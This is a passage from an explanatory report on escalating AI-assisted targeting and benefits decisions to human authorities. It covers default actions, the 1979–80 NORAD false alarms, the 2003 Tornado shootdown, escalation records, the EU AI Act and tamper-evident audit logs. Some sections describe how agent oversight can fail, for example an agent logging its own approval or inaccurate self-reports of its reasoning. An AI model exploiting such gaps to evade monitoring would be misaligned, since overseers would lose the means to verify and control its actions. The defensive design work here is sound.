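| Hold | Acting would be grave or permanent, and waiting is fairly safe | A lost opportunity, such as a weapons store that the enemy empties |
| Take a reversible step | The danger may grow during the wait, and staff can undo the step | Staff time, and sometimes alarm among people who see the step |
| Proceed within limits | Part of the action is urgent or beyond dispute | The rest of the action comes late |
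| Pass to a deputy | The decision cannot wait, and a deputy has the power to make it | Time for the deputy to read the file |

The word "hold" can be misleading. If the benefits agency holds the software's recommendation to stop a claimant's payments, she keeps her income, but if it holds the payments, she loses her income before anyone has decided. A new claimant gets nothing while the agency leaves her file alone. The rule should state what continues during the wait, such as "payments continue" or "the compound stays off the strike list".

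A reversible step for the compound would be to send a drone to watch it. For a new claim, the agency could proceed within limits by paying part of the money. Suppose the full benefit is $400 a week and there is a 70% chance that the claim is sound. Paying in full during a one-week review would lose the agency $120 on average, some of which it may later recover. If it pays nothing, there is a 70% chance that an entitled person goes without a week's income, and back pay won't restore her home if she loses it. Paying only enough for food and rent would reduce the agency's risk and still prevent the worst harm. If the review took ten weeks, the average loss from paying in full would rise to $1,200, which would give the agency a reason to finish sooner.

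### When silence should not count as approval

Some governments treat a routine application as granted if the office reviewing it misses its deadline. That makes sense for a permit to put tables outside a café, because granting one by mistake does little harm and the applicant would otherwise be harmed by the office's delay.

A strike, or a decision to stop someone's income, should not go ahead until the authority answers. A commander may be silent because she agrees, because she is still reading or because the message never arrived, and her staff cannot tell which. Counting silence as approval would also approve the most cases when reviewers are busiest. In the earlier example, three reviewers left 156 benefit cases waiting at the end of the day. If the software had recommended stopping payments in all of them, the agency would cut off 156 claimants without anyone looking at their files.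 Staff who wanted an approval could get one by sending the request late at night, and nobody could later explain why the authority had agreed.

Sometimes waiting does more harm than acting, as it would for a crew facing an incoming missile. A family without food suffers as much from an unanswered request as from a refusal. In both cases, an authority can grant limited power in advance, so nobody has to treat silence as consent. A commander does this for an air-defence crew through its rules of engagement. The commander has to define the conditions for firing and can be asked to justify them.

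Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that a human override in the last seconds is the least reliable safeguard in combat, because the operator is under stress and knows no more than the system does. He wants commanders to decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against mistaken attacks, and operators to watch for signs that the whole system is failing. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development platform, describes a commander with only 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a partner's AI recommends, and a legal officer with 30 seconds to advise.

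Santoro's argument is strongest when the operator has nothing to check the system against. US missile-warning crews had several independent checks in 1979 and 1980, while a Patriot crew in 2003 had very few.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Four US command posts watched for a Soviet missile attack. One belonged to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint command with Canada, and another to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its backup in Maryland. Satellites detected the heat of a launch and radars tracked the missile, so each could confirm or contradict the other. An intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine could take less.

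When a warning was ambiguous, the command posts held a conference by telephone. Two senators who investigated the false alarms, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, list three levels:

| Conference | Who joined | Times called, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 for routine events, 147 for possible threats |
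| Threat assessment | More senior people as well, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the President | Never |

Duty officers assessed a possible threat about once every four days and rarely had to wake anyone senior. NORAD's commander ended a missile display conference by judging whether the available data showed a threat to North America.

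On 9 November 1979, test data simulating an attack entered NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. An officer at the Pentagon centre called a threat assessment conference. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo to President Carter, which White House aide Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed readings that a real attack could not have produced. The satellites were working but had detected no launches, and the radars had found no missiles. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD reached its assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared. Either delay could have used up much of the warning time for a submarine-launched missile.

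Ten fighters took off, but no nuclear-armed aircraft moved, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war also took off, without the President on board.

A real launch could also lead to a threat assessment conference. In March 1980, the possible paths of a Soviet missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began.

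On 3 June 1980, a faulty circuit at NORAD began inserting the digit 2 at random into messages to the other command posts. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its data came by another route. The timings below combine those in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) and Budura's NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
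|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles, and soon 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| About 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and its duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| About 25 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

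Hart and Goldwater learned from interviews that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts saw different numbers. The duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling it also triggered the launch of an airborne command post in the Pacific, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. A request for senior judgement should not automatically start an action of this kind. The decision that closes a case also has to reach everyone who received the alarm in time to stop them from acting.

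SAC's default action was to have bomber crews start their engines, which was reversible. In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air, but by 1980 they waited on the ground and needed an early start to escape an attack. Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that the crews had done nothing irreversible. They never taxied, and SAC could order them to shut down the engines. But SAC could not control how the Soviet Union might respond. Journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect the US alert and raise their own, and a defence official would not rule this out, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive also cites Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor, who argues that the false alarms could have had worse results during a political crisis. A command should therefore ask how an opponent would interpret a step before calling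 it reversible.

The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time a missile display conference began within two minutes and lasted about two minutes. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) also counts a threat assessment conference that day, which would bring the total to five. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written the same afternoon, places the response below that level, so the senators' count of four is probably right.

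SAC then changed its default action. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. The new orders required him, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. Budura adds that SAC would wait until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or SAC had direct satellite data. If the satellites were down, direct data from a radar would be enough.

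Brown gave much of the credit to human judgement. The crews were able to judge well because they had separate sensors, separate lines and frequent practice. But the record covers only false alarms and harmless launches, so it can't show whether they would have recognised a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion after the officers dismissed the data on 3 June, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that followed stray data. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real alarm.

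### The Tornado shot down in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to the British inquiry's summary, quoted in The Register (2004). A symbol on their screen identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and so could have destroyed the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

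Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the causes included a failure of the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the inquiry suspected a power failure, and the equipment had appeared normal to the Tornado's crew. The crew therefore had no reason to identify themselves in another way. The Patriot crew had no reliable way to distinguish a friendly aircraft that did not answer the signal from an enemy aircraft.

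Vital parts of the battery's communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, so the battery was operating on its own. FlightGlobal gives this as the reason for the wrong classification. The Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* lists it among several contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, and the procedures for identifying friendly aircraft. More likely, the criteria caused the wrong classification, and the missing equipment kept the crew from contacting people who might have corrected it.

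The British board concluded that the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. Waiting might therefore have saved two lives, but if the symbol had been right, the battery crew might have died. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. NORAD's duty officers, by contrast, dismissed possible threats every week.

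Santoro could cite the crew as people who had too little time and information to correct a machine. But others had set the classification criteria and the rules of engagement well before that night, and the board found fault with both. Making a decision earlier helps only if someone tests it against cases such as a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed. The loss that night was one of two such losses to coalition air defences within months, according to another article in The Cove.

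The useful time to escalate was when the battery went into service without its communications, because the minute available later was too short to convene a conference. A commander could then have routed returning aircraft around the battery, sent its crew the flight times or narrowed the conditions for firing on a single target.

### Deadlines and deputies

Staff should set a deadline by working backwards from the last moment a decision would still be useful. If the enemy may empty the compound at noon and an aircraft needs two hours to prepare and arrive, the commander must decide by 10:00. A deputy who needs 30 minutes to read the file should receive the case at 9:30 if the commander has not answered.

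Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, seems to have reasoned similarly during one of the false alarms. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, quoted by the National Security Archive, Brzezinski knew that the President would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski waited for confirmation before calling the President, and learned that the alarm was false one minute before he meant to call. The account is second-hand, but it shows how little time a deadline may leave for checking.

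Anyone who may have to wait for an answer should know the deputy's name in advance. Under White House instructions from 1977, the duty officer had to bring the national security adviser into a missile attack conference or, if the adviser was unavailable, the deputy adviser. A deputy needs the same file as the absent authority, including the doubts, and should not be the person who proposed the action. If the law or the commander's orders forbid delegation, the case has to wait for the authority or go to someone higher. If the deputy does not answer either, the default action applies, because nobody gains new powers when a deadline passes.

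A second check also needs a time limit. The Cove proposes that units require another officer to authorise AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk, and that they specify that officer's rank and the longest delay the check may add. If the time runs out before that officer answers, the strike should remain unauthorised unless the orders already cover the emergency.

In a benefits agency, a deadline should protect the claimant from the agency's slowness. If staff suspend a payment while they investigate, the suspension could end automatically after five working days unless a named official renews it and gives a reason. Without that rule, a suspension could last for months because nobody reopened the file.

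### Lost contact and changed facts

A person who loses contact with the deciding authority should keep only the powers that the authority granted for that situation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applies the same principle to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as drones, which must be designed so that if they lose contact, they do not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Orders for a cut-off unit should be equally specific about what it may do in self-defence, what it must leave alone and how long the orders last.

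The unit also has to know when it has lost contact. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts so that they could see the line was open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. When the faulty circuit changed some of the zeros to twos, the messages appeared to report an attack. Engineers later gave the filler a different format that reports only the state of the line. An organisation that sends test messages along its escalation path should make sure that no person or program can mistake one for a real case.

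Approvals also need to expire. Suppose the commander approves a strike on the compound at 8:00, valid until noon, because the drone shows only guards inside, and a bus full of people arrives at 9:00. The approval no longer fits the facts, even though it has not expired. An approval should therefore state an end time and the facts it depends on, such as who is in the compound, which weapon the aircraft carries and how much civilian harm staff expect. If one of these facts changes, the person about to act must stop and ask again. In the benefits agency, an approval to stop payments should lapse if the claimant sends a document that explains the shared account.

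Some facts, like the Tornado's flight path, change too quickly for a new request. In that case, the system should keep rechecking its classification for as long as the crew can still withhold fire, and make any change obvious to them.

### Acting first and answering afterwards

Emergency authority lets someone act before the usual authority answers, on condition that others review the act afterwards. For example, a caseworker might be able to pay a week's rent and food money when a claimant faces eviction that night. A command might allow a battery to fire on a missile that is about to hit it. In both cases, the rules should state who may use the power, define the emergency, and allow no more than the emergency requires. The caseworker, for instance, should not be able to approve the whole claim.

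Whoever used the power should report it as soon as the danger has passed, and someone who took no part should examine the decision within a fixed time. The Cove suggests a review of AI-derived strikes that identifies the model, its stated confidence, what staff verified and any doubts about the training data. The reviewer should judge the person on what they could have known at the time, because a crew that expects punishment for every reasonable mistake may hesitate when a real missile comes.

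The review also has to cover the rules. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", followed existing procedures and was not negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board reached the more useful conclusion that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to keep a crew from classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile and firing on it. Both findings can be true, but if the reviewers had examined only the crew's conduct, another crew could have followed the same rules and shot down another friendly aircraft.

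Reviewers should look at near misses too. On 28 May 1980, false missile counts appeared at SAC for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. NORAD began a technical investigation, but when another false alarm came on 3 June, SAC's duty officer still had orders to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. Engineers then installed software to catch the error, but it failed to do so on 6 June. A quick check of SAC's orders after the first incident might have kept the bomber crews in their barracks on both later dates, even before anyone found the faulty circuit.

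## What each escalation state must record

Anyone who later reviews a decision depends on what people wrote down at the time. An escalation record links the entries that show what was escalated, why, to whom, on what evidence and with what result. Each entry also gives the escalation state, the status of the case at that moment. A single label such as "pending" is too vague, because it could mean that a lawyer is reading the file, an analyst is waiting for a drone or nobody has opened the notice.

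### Seven states and the moves between them

| Move | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| New case to raised | The software when it detects a trigger, any user, or a clerk who passes on a complaint |
| Raised to assigned | The duty officer or casework supervisor, who names a reviewer and a deciding authority |
| Assigned to under review | The reviewer, by accepting the case |
| Under review to returned for information | The reviewer or the deciding authority |
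| Returned for information to under review | The reviewer, when the information arrives or plainly will not |
| Under review to decided | The deciding authority alone |
| Any open state to expired | The software, when the deadline passes |
| Decided or expired to reopened | The deciding authority, that person's superior or an appeal body |
| Reopened to assigned | The duty officer or casework supervisor |

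The software can open a case or let it expire, but it cannot decide one. Nobody can withdraw a case, because a superior could then press a junior analyst to take back an awkward question. A user who raises a case by mistake has to ask the deciding authority to record that nothing was wrong.

If a commander reviews an urgent case alone, the record still needs separate entries for the review and the decision, even if they are seconds apart. The review entry shows what the commander looked at. When someone acts under emergency authority, staff should raise the case afterwards and include the action already taken in the opening entry.

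When a case expires, the default action applies but nobody has decided anything, so staff should reopen the case if the question still matters.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a system that records allowed, blocked, pending and approved actions as separate states. That is better than a single "pending" label for everything unfinished, but it would not distinguish an unopened case from one waiting for evidence.

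When a case is returned for information, the record should state what is missing and how to get it. An entry that only reads "needs more work" gives nobody a task, and the case can easily sit for weeks. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for recording the reasoning of AI agents, includes a useful invented example. An agent reports a 92% chance of success on a northern route, but conditions there differ from those the model covers. The record marks clearance as deferred, identifies the missing fact (a current observation of the route) and proposes a limited drone check to obtain it. When the evidence arrives, the agent adds a new version of the record and keeps the old one.

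### The fields for each state

Every entry needs the case number, the time, the previous and new states, and the name of the person or program that made the entry. Its other contents depend on the state.

| State | What the entry adds |
|---|---|
| Raised | Exact output, model and configuration version, sources and their dates, trigger, rule at issue, confidence, default action, deadline, person notified |
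| Assigned | Reviewer, deciding authority, deputy, and the time each received notice |
| Under review | Evidence the reviewer saw, findings, any disagreement |
| Returned for information | Missing fact, who will supply it, and by when |
| Decided | Decision, reasons, evidence the authority saw, dissent, conditions, action taken |
| Expired | Missed deadline, who held the case, default action applied |
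| Reopened | New evidence or objection, who brought it, and whether the old decision stands meanwhile |

The record must include the exact output, because a language model may word its answer differently if someone asks again, and a summary can omit the phrase that caused the doubt. It must also include the configuration, which covers the model's instructions, search settings, thresholds and tools. Two military commands can run the same model and get different proposals if only one of them lets it search older reports.

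The evidence a person saw often differs from the evidence available to the organisation. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose a continuous archive of a military AI system's actions, sequence of decisions and operator inputs for later operational and legal reviews. An archive of inputs would show that the commander pressed "approve", but not whether the screen displayed the date of the image.

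The decision fields should also show whether the person exercised independent judgement. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a scheme by Solozobov that gives human overrides their own group of fields for this purpose. An organisation should fill in the same fields when the person accepts the output, because approvals need reasons too.

### A complete record for the old-imagery target

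The following invented record covers the staff assistant's proposal of the walled compound on 14 October 2026. A real record would name each person as well as the post.

| State and time | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, 06:10, by the assistant's rule check | Exact output | "The walled compound at site 31 is a weapons store. Propose for target list." |
| | Model and configuration | Model 4.2, configuration 17 |
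| | Sources and dates | Satellite image, 3 October 2023; informant's report of men unloading crates, 12 March 2024 |
| | Trigger | Newest image more than six months old |
| | Rule at issue | Headquarters standing order 12, paragraph 4, on the age of imagery |
| | Confidence | Model's probability: 78%. Evidence: weak, with one old image and one unconfirmed report |
| | Default action and deadline | Compound stays off the strike list; decision due by 18:00 |
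| | Person notified | Duty targeting officer, who opened the notice at 06:14 |
| Assigned, 06:20, by the targeting officer | People | Imagery analyst reviews; commander decides; deputy takes over at 17:30. All received notice at 06:20 |
| Under review, 06:35, by the analyst | Evidence seen | Both sources, and a report of a clinic dated 19 August 2026 that the assistant had not cited |
| Returned for information, 07:05, by the analyst | Missing fact | Present use of the compound; drone unit to send video by 14:00 |
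| Under review, 13:20, by the analyst | Evidence seen | 70 minutes of drone video: about 20 people queuing, some with children; no guards |
| | Finding | A weapons store is very unlikely (about 10%). Confidence in that estimate is moderate, because nobody has seen inside |
| | Legal advice | Judge advocate: no lawful basis for a strike on this evidence |
| Decided, 15:10, by the commander | Decision | Proposal rejected |
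| | Evidence seen | The 2023 image, both reports, six stills from the video, the analyst's finding and the legal advice |
| | Reasons | Recent evidence points to a clinic, and the evidence of weapons is more than two years old |
| | Dissent | A second analyst puts the chance of weapons at 40%, because the drone did not cover the rear building |
| | Conditions | Compound goes on the no-strike list; intelligence staff check it again by 14 January 2027, or sooner on new evidence |
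| | Action taken | 15:25: targeting officer removes the proposal and tells everyone who received it. 15:40: programme owner starts to check why the assistant missed the August report |

Recording the dissent takes one line, and the next analyst can see from it exactly where to look. The missed report matters beyond this case because the assistant may be overlooking recent reports about other targets.

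### What a filled-in form can prove

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists four things a reader should be able to do with a decision record and the items it cites: explain the decision, see its limits, reproduce it and challenge it. The limits are clear in the record of the compound, where the commander rejected a target but did not establish that the building is a clinic. A reader cannot fully reproduce the decision because it involved judgement, which Brandes accepts as long as the record makes this plain.

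Software can check whether a form has its required fields, but that is a weak test. Brandes made 164 versions of three invented records, put one defect in each version, and ran them through a standard format check. The check rejected every version that was missing a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the limits and the route of challenge were all blank. Because Brandes designed the defects, the results do not show how often real staff leave such gaps.

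European law requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict content. Brandes examined a small sample of 25 published statements from 25 platforms, using a language model to grade them and checking the grades himself. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. An agency that gives its caseworkers a box marked "reasons" can expect some of them to cite a policy without explaining why it applies.

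When the record is written also matters. US courts reviewing a federal agency's action consider the grounds the agency gave when it acted and distrust reasons it supplies later. A commander who writes up a strike after learning the result may honestly remember the evidence as stronger than it was.

Some records are false when they are written. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi et al., in which some respondents described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. An auditor cannot detect this from the form alone and needs evidence from outside it. For example, if the commander's entry lists six stills from the video, the video server should have its own record that the commander opened them.

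### The five-plane architecture

Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes software that would interrupt an agent and record the interruption in the same process. Each plane is a layer of control. The reasoning plane determines whether an action is allowed, and the other four enforce that decision on the network, identities, the machine that runs the agent, and the data.

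The reasoning plane can step in at seven points, from the moment the agent forms a plan to the sealing of the record. One of its possible responses is to escalate, which works as follows:

1. The plane finds that a plan exceeds a limit, such as the level of risk set for the person who gave the agent its task.
2. It saves the agent's current state, sends the context to a named authority and registers the case as pending approval.
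3. The agent waits.
4. The authority accepts or rejects the plan, or answers in another way, for instance by changing the action, removing some of the agent's permissions or passing the case higher.
5. The agent resumes or stops accordingly.

Two details need changing before a headquarters could use this for targets. Tallam allows the authority to be a more privileged AI agent, but a proposal to use force should go to a person. The escalation step also has no deadline, although two of the other responses do, so a case could wait indefinitely without reaching the expired state.

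For each decision, the software seals an evidence record with six parts:

| Part | For the staff assistant |
|---|---|
| Full chain of delegation | Commander, targeting officer, staff assistant, search agent |
| Decision | Escalate to the commander |
| Rules that produced it | Standing order 12, paragraph 4 |
| Result on each enforcement plane | Data plane blocked the change to the target list |
| Links to related records | The officer's request and the search agent's records |
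| Cryptographic seal | A signature that reveals later changes |

The chain of delegation is the most valuable part for an auditor, because a log that records only the search agent would not show whose authority the agent was using. But the six parts include no fields for the evidence the commander saw, the commander's reasons or any dissent, so a headquarters would have to add them.

Tallam also wants auditors to be able to set an outer limit on what the system could have done, even when some records are missing. In 1,000 simulated workflows, reconstructions from partial records never left out an action that had happened. The tests covered only the core software, with simulated agents and enforcement planes, so they do not show how the design would perform in a working headquarters. The design also depends on agents that can be interrupted. Most current agents can be interrupted when they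 are about to use a tool, but few can be interrupted when they form a plan.

### Why ordinary logs may not be enough

Programmers usually write logs to find faults, and each programmer chooses what to record, so an entry may include a tool's name and an error code but not who approved the action. *Auditable Agents* warns that a dashboard of prompts and tool names can fail an audit if it leaves out approvals and the caller's identity. *Right to History* (2026) finds a similar gap in two common kits for building agents. Both let a developer pause an agent for approval, but one keeps no verifiable history of the pause and the other treats approval as an on-off setting.

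Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through an invented case that shows what else can go wrong. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its written policy is more precise. A signed-in person must approve, in advance, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway each keep a log. Zhao compares them for three emails:

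- For one email, all three logs agree, and the person approved the permission four seconds before delivery.
- For another, the agent logged that a user clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the server issued no permission. This single exception disproves the firm's claim.
- For the last, the firm lost the server's log while moving its storage. Nobody can tell whether the email followed the policy.

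An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the email with the click, because the agent was recording its own approval. The same could happen if the staff assistant logged "commander approved". The approval should come from a system the assistant cannot write to and be tied to the exact wording of the proposal, so that nobody can attach it to a later version. Even then, as Zhao acknowledges, the logs cannot show what the approver understood.

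An approval log also cannot show what the agent considered and dropped. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. For the compound, such a log might have shown whether the assistant failed to find the August report or found it and ignored it. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are not always accurate, so an auditor should check these entries against the list of files the assistant opened.

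### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets rules for "high-risk" systems on logging (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*) and human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*). Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include decisions on public benefits and remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd.

| | Article 12, logs | Article 14, human oversight |
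|---|---|---|
| General duty | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it |
| Remote biometric identification | Logs must cover each period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result | At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it |
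| Exceptions | None in the article | The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate |

The exception covers the fields in which governments are most likely to search for faces. Where it applies, a single officer could act on a match, although Article 12 would still require a log of the database and the input.

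Where the two-person rule does apply, the two people may not be fully independent. An explanatory recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both to come from the same organisation and one to be the system's operator, who may already believe the match. Each person should therefore enter a finding before seeing the other's, and the record should keep both.

For systems other than biometric identification, Article 12 gives the purposes of logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but does not list their contents. *Record keeping*, a guide to the Act, advises organisations to work out the contents from their risk assessment. Neither article requires a caseworker to record why she accepted or overrode an output. A benefits agency could comply with both and still be unable to explain why it stopped a payment, unless other law required it to give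 reasons.

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European headquarters could therefore use the staff assistant to choose targets without meeting either article. American rules also have a gap. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined how the Pentagon's process for buying software would apply to an imagined targeting program. The program's manager is subject to policy on responsible AI, but the core guidance requires no specific document on human oversight and no fixed check, before the main development phase, that oversight works.

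Civil agencies in Europe have time to prepare. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems already in use by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that installs benefits software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before either article applies.

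### Secrecy and privacy

The record of the compound refers to a satellite image, an informant and drone video, which may each have a different classification. It should cite them by reference number and leave the originals in the systems cleared to hold them. A reader without clearance should still see that an entry exists and whom to ask for it. Tallam makes the related point that an auditor must be able to tell a missing record from a case in which nothing happened.

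Staff also have to classify the full set of entries as well as each one, because an enemy who obtained a list of every target sent back for lack of recent imagery could see from it which areas the headquarters cannot observe.

The monitor built by Kekatos and colleagues can help keep records on computers cleared to hold them. It reports a violation as soon as someone opens a channel to an uncleared computer, before any record has moved. The researchers also considered a "sanitised" summary that still identifies the patient, which shows why removing the name field may not be enough to anonymise a record.

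In the benefits agency, the main concern is privacy. The file on the shared account contains bank details for both the claimant and her mother. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes keeping records tamper-evident enough for audit, with as little personal data as possible, and showing each role a different view. An auditor would see policy versions and overrides, while the person affected would see only the action that concerns her, the reason claimed for it, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy. An engineer investigating the matching software rarely needs to know whose account it was.

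### Retention and tamper evidence

The EU Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft guide, gives the same period. Six months is short for an escalation record, because a claimant may learn of a decision only when the agency demands its money back a year later, and an inquiry into a strike can begin after everyone involved has changed posts. The agency should keep the record at least until the last date for an appeal or inquiry, and longer if one has begun.

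There must also be a rule for deleting records. In Kekatos and colleagues' evacuation example, the monitor allows an agent to purge the last copy of a record only if someone has recently released it from retention. Without this rule, a routine clean-up could destroy the only evidence of a contested decision.

An organisation can make changes detectable by chaining entries. Software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the entry changes, and includes it in the next entry. If someone alters or removes an old entry, the hash stored in the following entry no longer matches. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) combines storage that permits only additions with explicit entries for decisions, so a correction appears as a new entry and the original remains.

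Tallam tested a chain by deleting one entry at random in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions and missed those that removed the newest entry, which no later entry refers to. When the software also kept a signed statement of the latest fingerprint, it detected every deletion. Random deletion probably makes the plain chain look safer than it is, because someone who wants to hide a decision may well delete it while it is still the newest entry. Another office should hold the signed statements, and for grave decisions it should receive one immediately.

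Chaining makes it harder to delete personal data, since removing an old entry looks like tampering. The agency can instead delete the entry's content and keep its fingerprint, which shows that the entry existed and where it belonged. Chaining also can't reveal an escalation that nobody recorded, so an auditor has to compare the escalation records with an independent source, such as the complete list of payments stopped.

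### What an auditor can measure

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | Outputs that met a trigger but that nobody escalated, divided by all that met one | The escalation records contain none of them |
| Needless escalations | Escalations that met no trigger and raised no real doubt, divided by all escalations | An output that turns out to be right may still have deserved review |
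| Expiries | Expired cases divided by all cases whose deadline has passed or that someone decided in time | Staff can lower it by setting late deadlines |
| Reversals | Decisions changed after reopening, divided by all decisions | It counts only the mistakes that somebody contested |
| Time to decision | Median time from raised to decided, and the time for the slowest tenth | It leaves out cases that are still open |

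Suppose the benefits agency escalates 2,000 outputs in a month and lets 20,000 through. Reviewers find that 1,600 of the escalations were warranted and 400 were needless. To look for missed cases, an auditor draws 400 of the 20,000 at random and finds that 8, or 2%, should have gone to a person. That suggests about 400 missed cases in all. Together with the 1,600 warranted escalations, that makes about 2,000 outputs that needed review, of which the agency missed about a fifth. With a sample of this size, the true number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 800, so the auditor may want a larger sample.

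Zero is not the best value for any single measure, since an agency can eliminate needless escalations by escalating nothing. Tallam recommends a target range for the share of actions sent to a person, because with too few escalations serious actions go unreviewed, and too many exhaust the reviewers. He also proposes counting "false denies", the legitimate actions that the controls block.

Recording a separate time for each state shows where delays arise. The decision on the compound took nine hours, but the case spent six and a quarter of them waiting for drone video, so more lawyers would not have made it faster. The auditor should also report how long each open case has waited. Otherwise, an agency that decides easy cases in a day and leaves the hard ones untouched will appear quick.

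### Seeded tests

An auditor can also measure missed cases with a seeded test, by inserting cases that should trigger an escalation, such as proposals based on old images, and counting how many reach a reviewer.

Suppose the auditor plants 300 cases and the system misses none. If the system's true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make it less likely, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6%. For an agency with 300 outputs a day that need review, a 1% miss rate would mean about three missed cases a day.

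The limit applies only to cases like the planted ones. If all 300 involve old images, the test gives no information about conflicts with the law or conclusions beyond the system's role. If they are split equally among three triggers, with 100 cases each, a test with no misses limits the miss rate for each trigger only to about 3%. The cases must also differ, because 300 copies of one proposal with new place names test little more than a single case. To measure needless escalations, the auditor should add ordinary cases that need no review.

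The planted cases must look real, because reviewers who recognise a test may take more care than usual. The danger is that someone mistakes a planted case for a real one, as happened at NORAD in 1979 when simulated attack data appeared on its live display. The software that carries out decisions should therefore block the planted cases by their case numbers, and someone who knows about the test should watch it throughout. For proposals to use force, it is safer to run the test on a separate copy of the system, even though staff may guess that it is a test.

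A clean result also applies only to the model version tested, so a command has to repeat its seeded tests with each new model. It will need a large stock of test cases, or the reviewers will soon recognise them.

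## Why human approval can fail as a check

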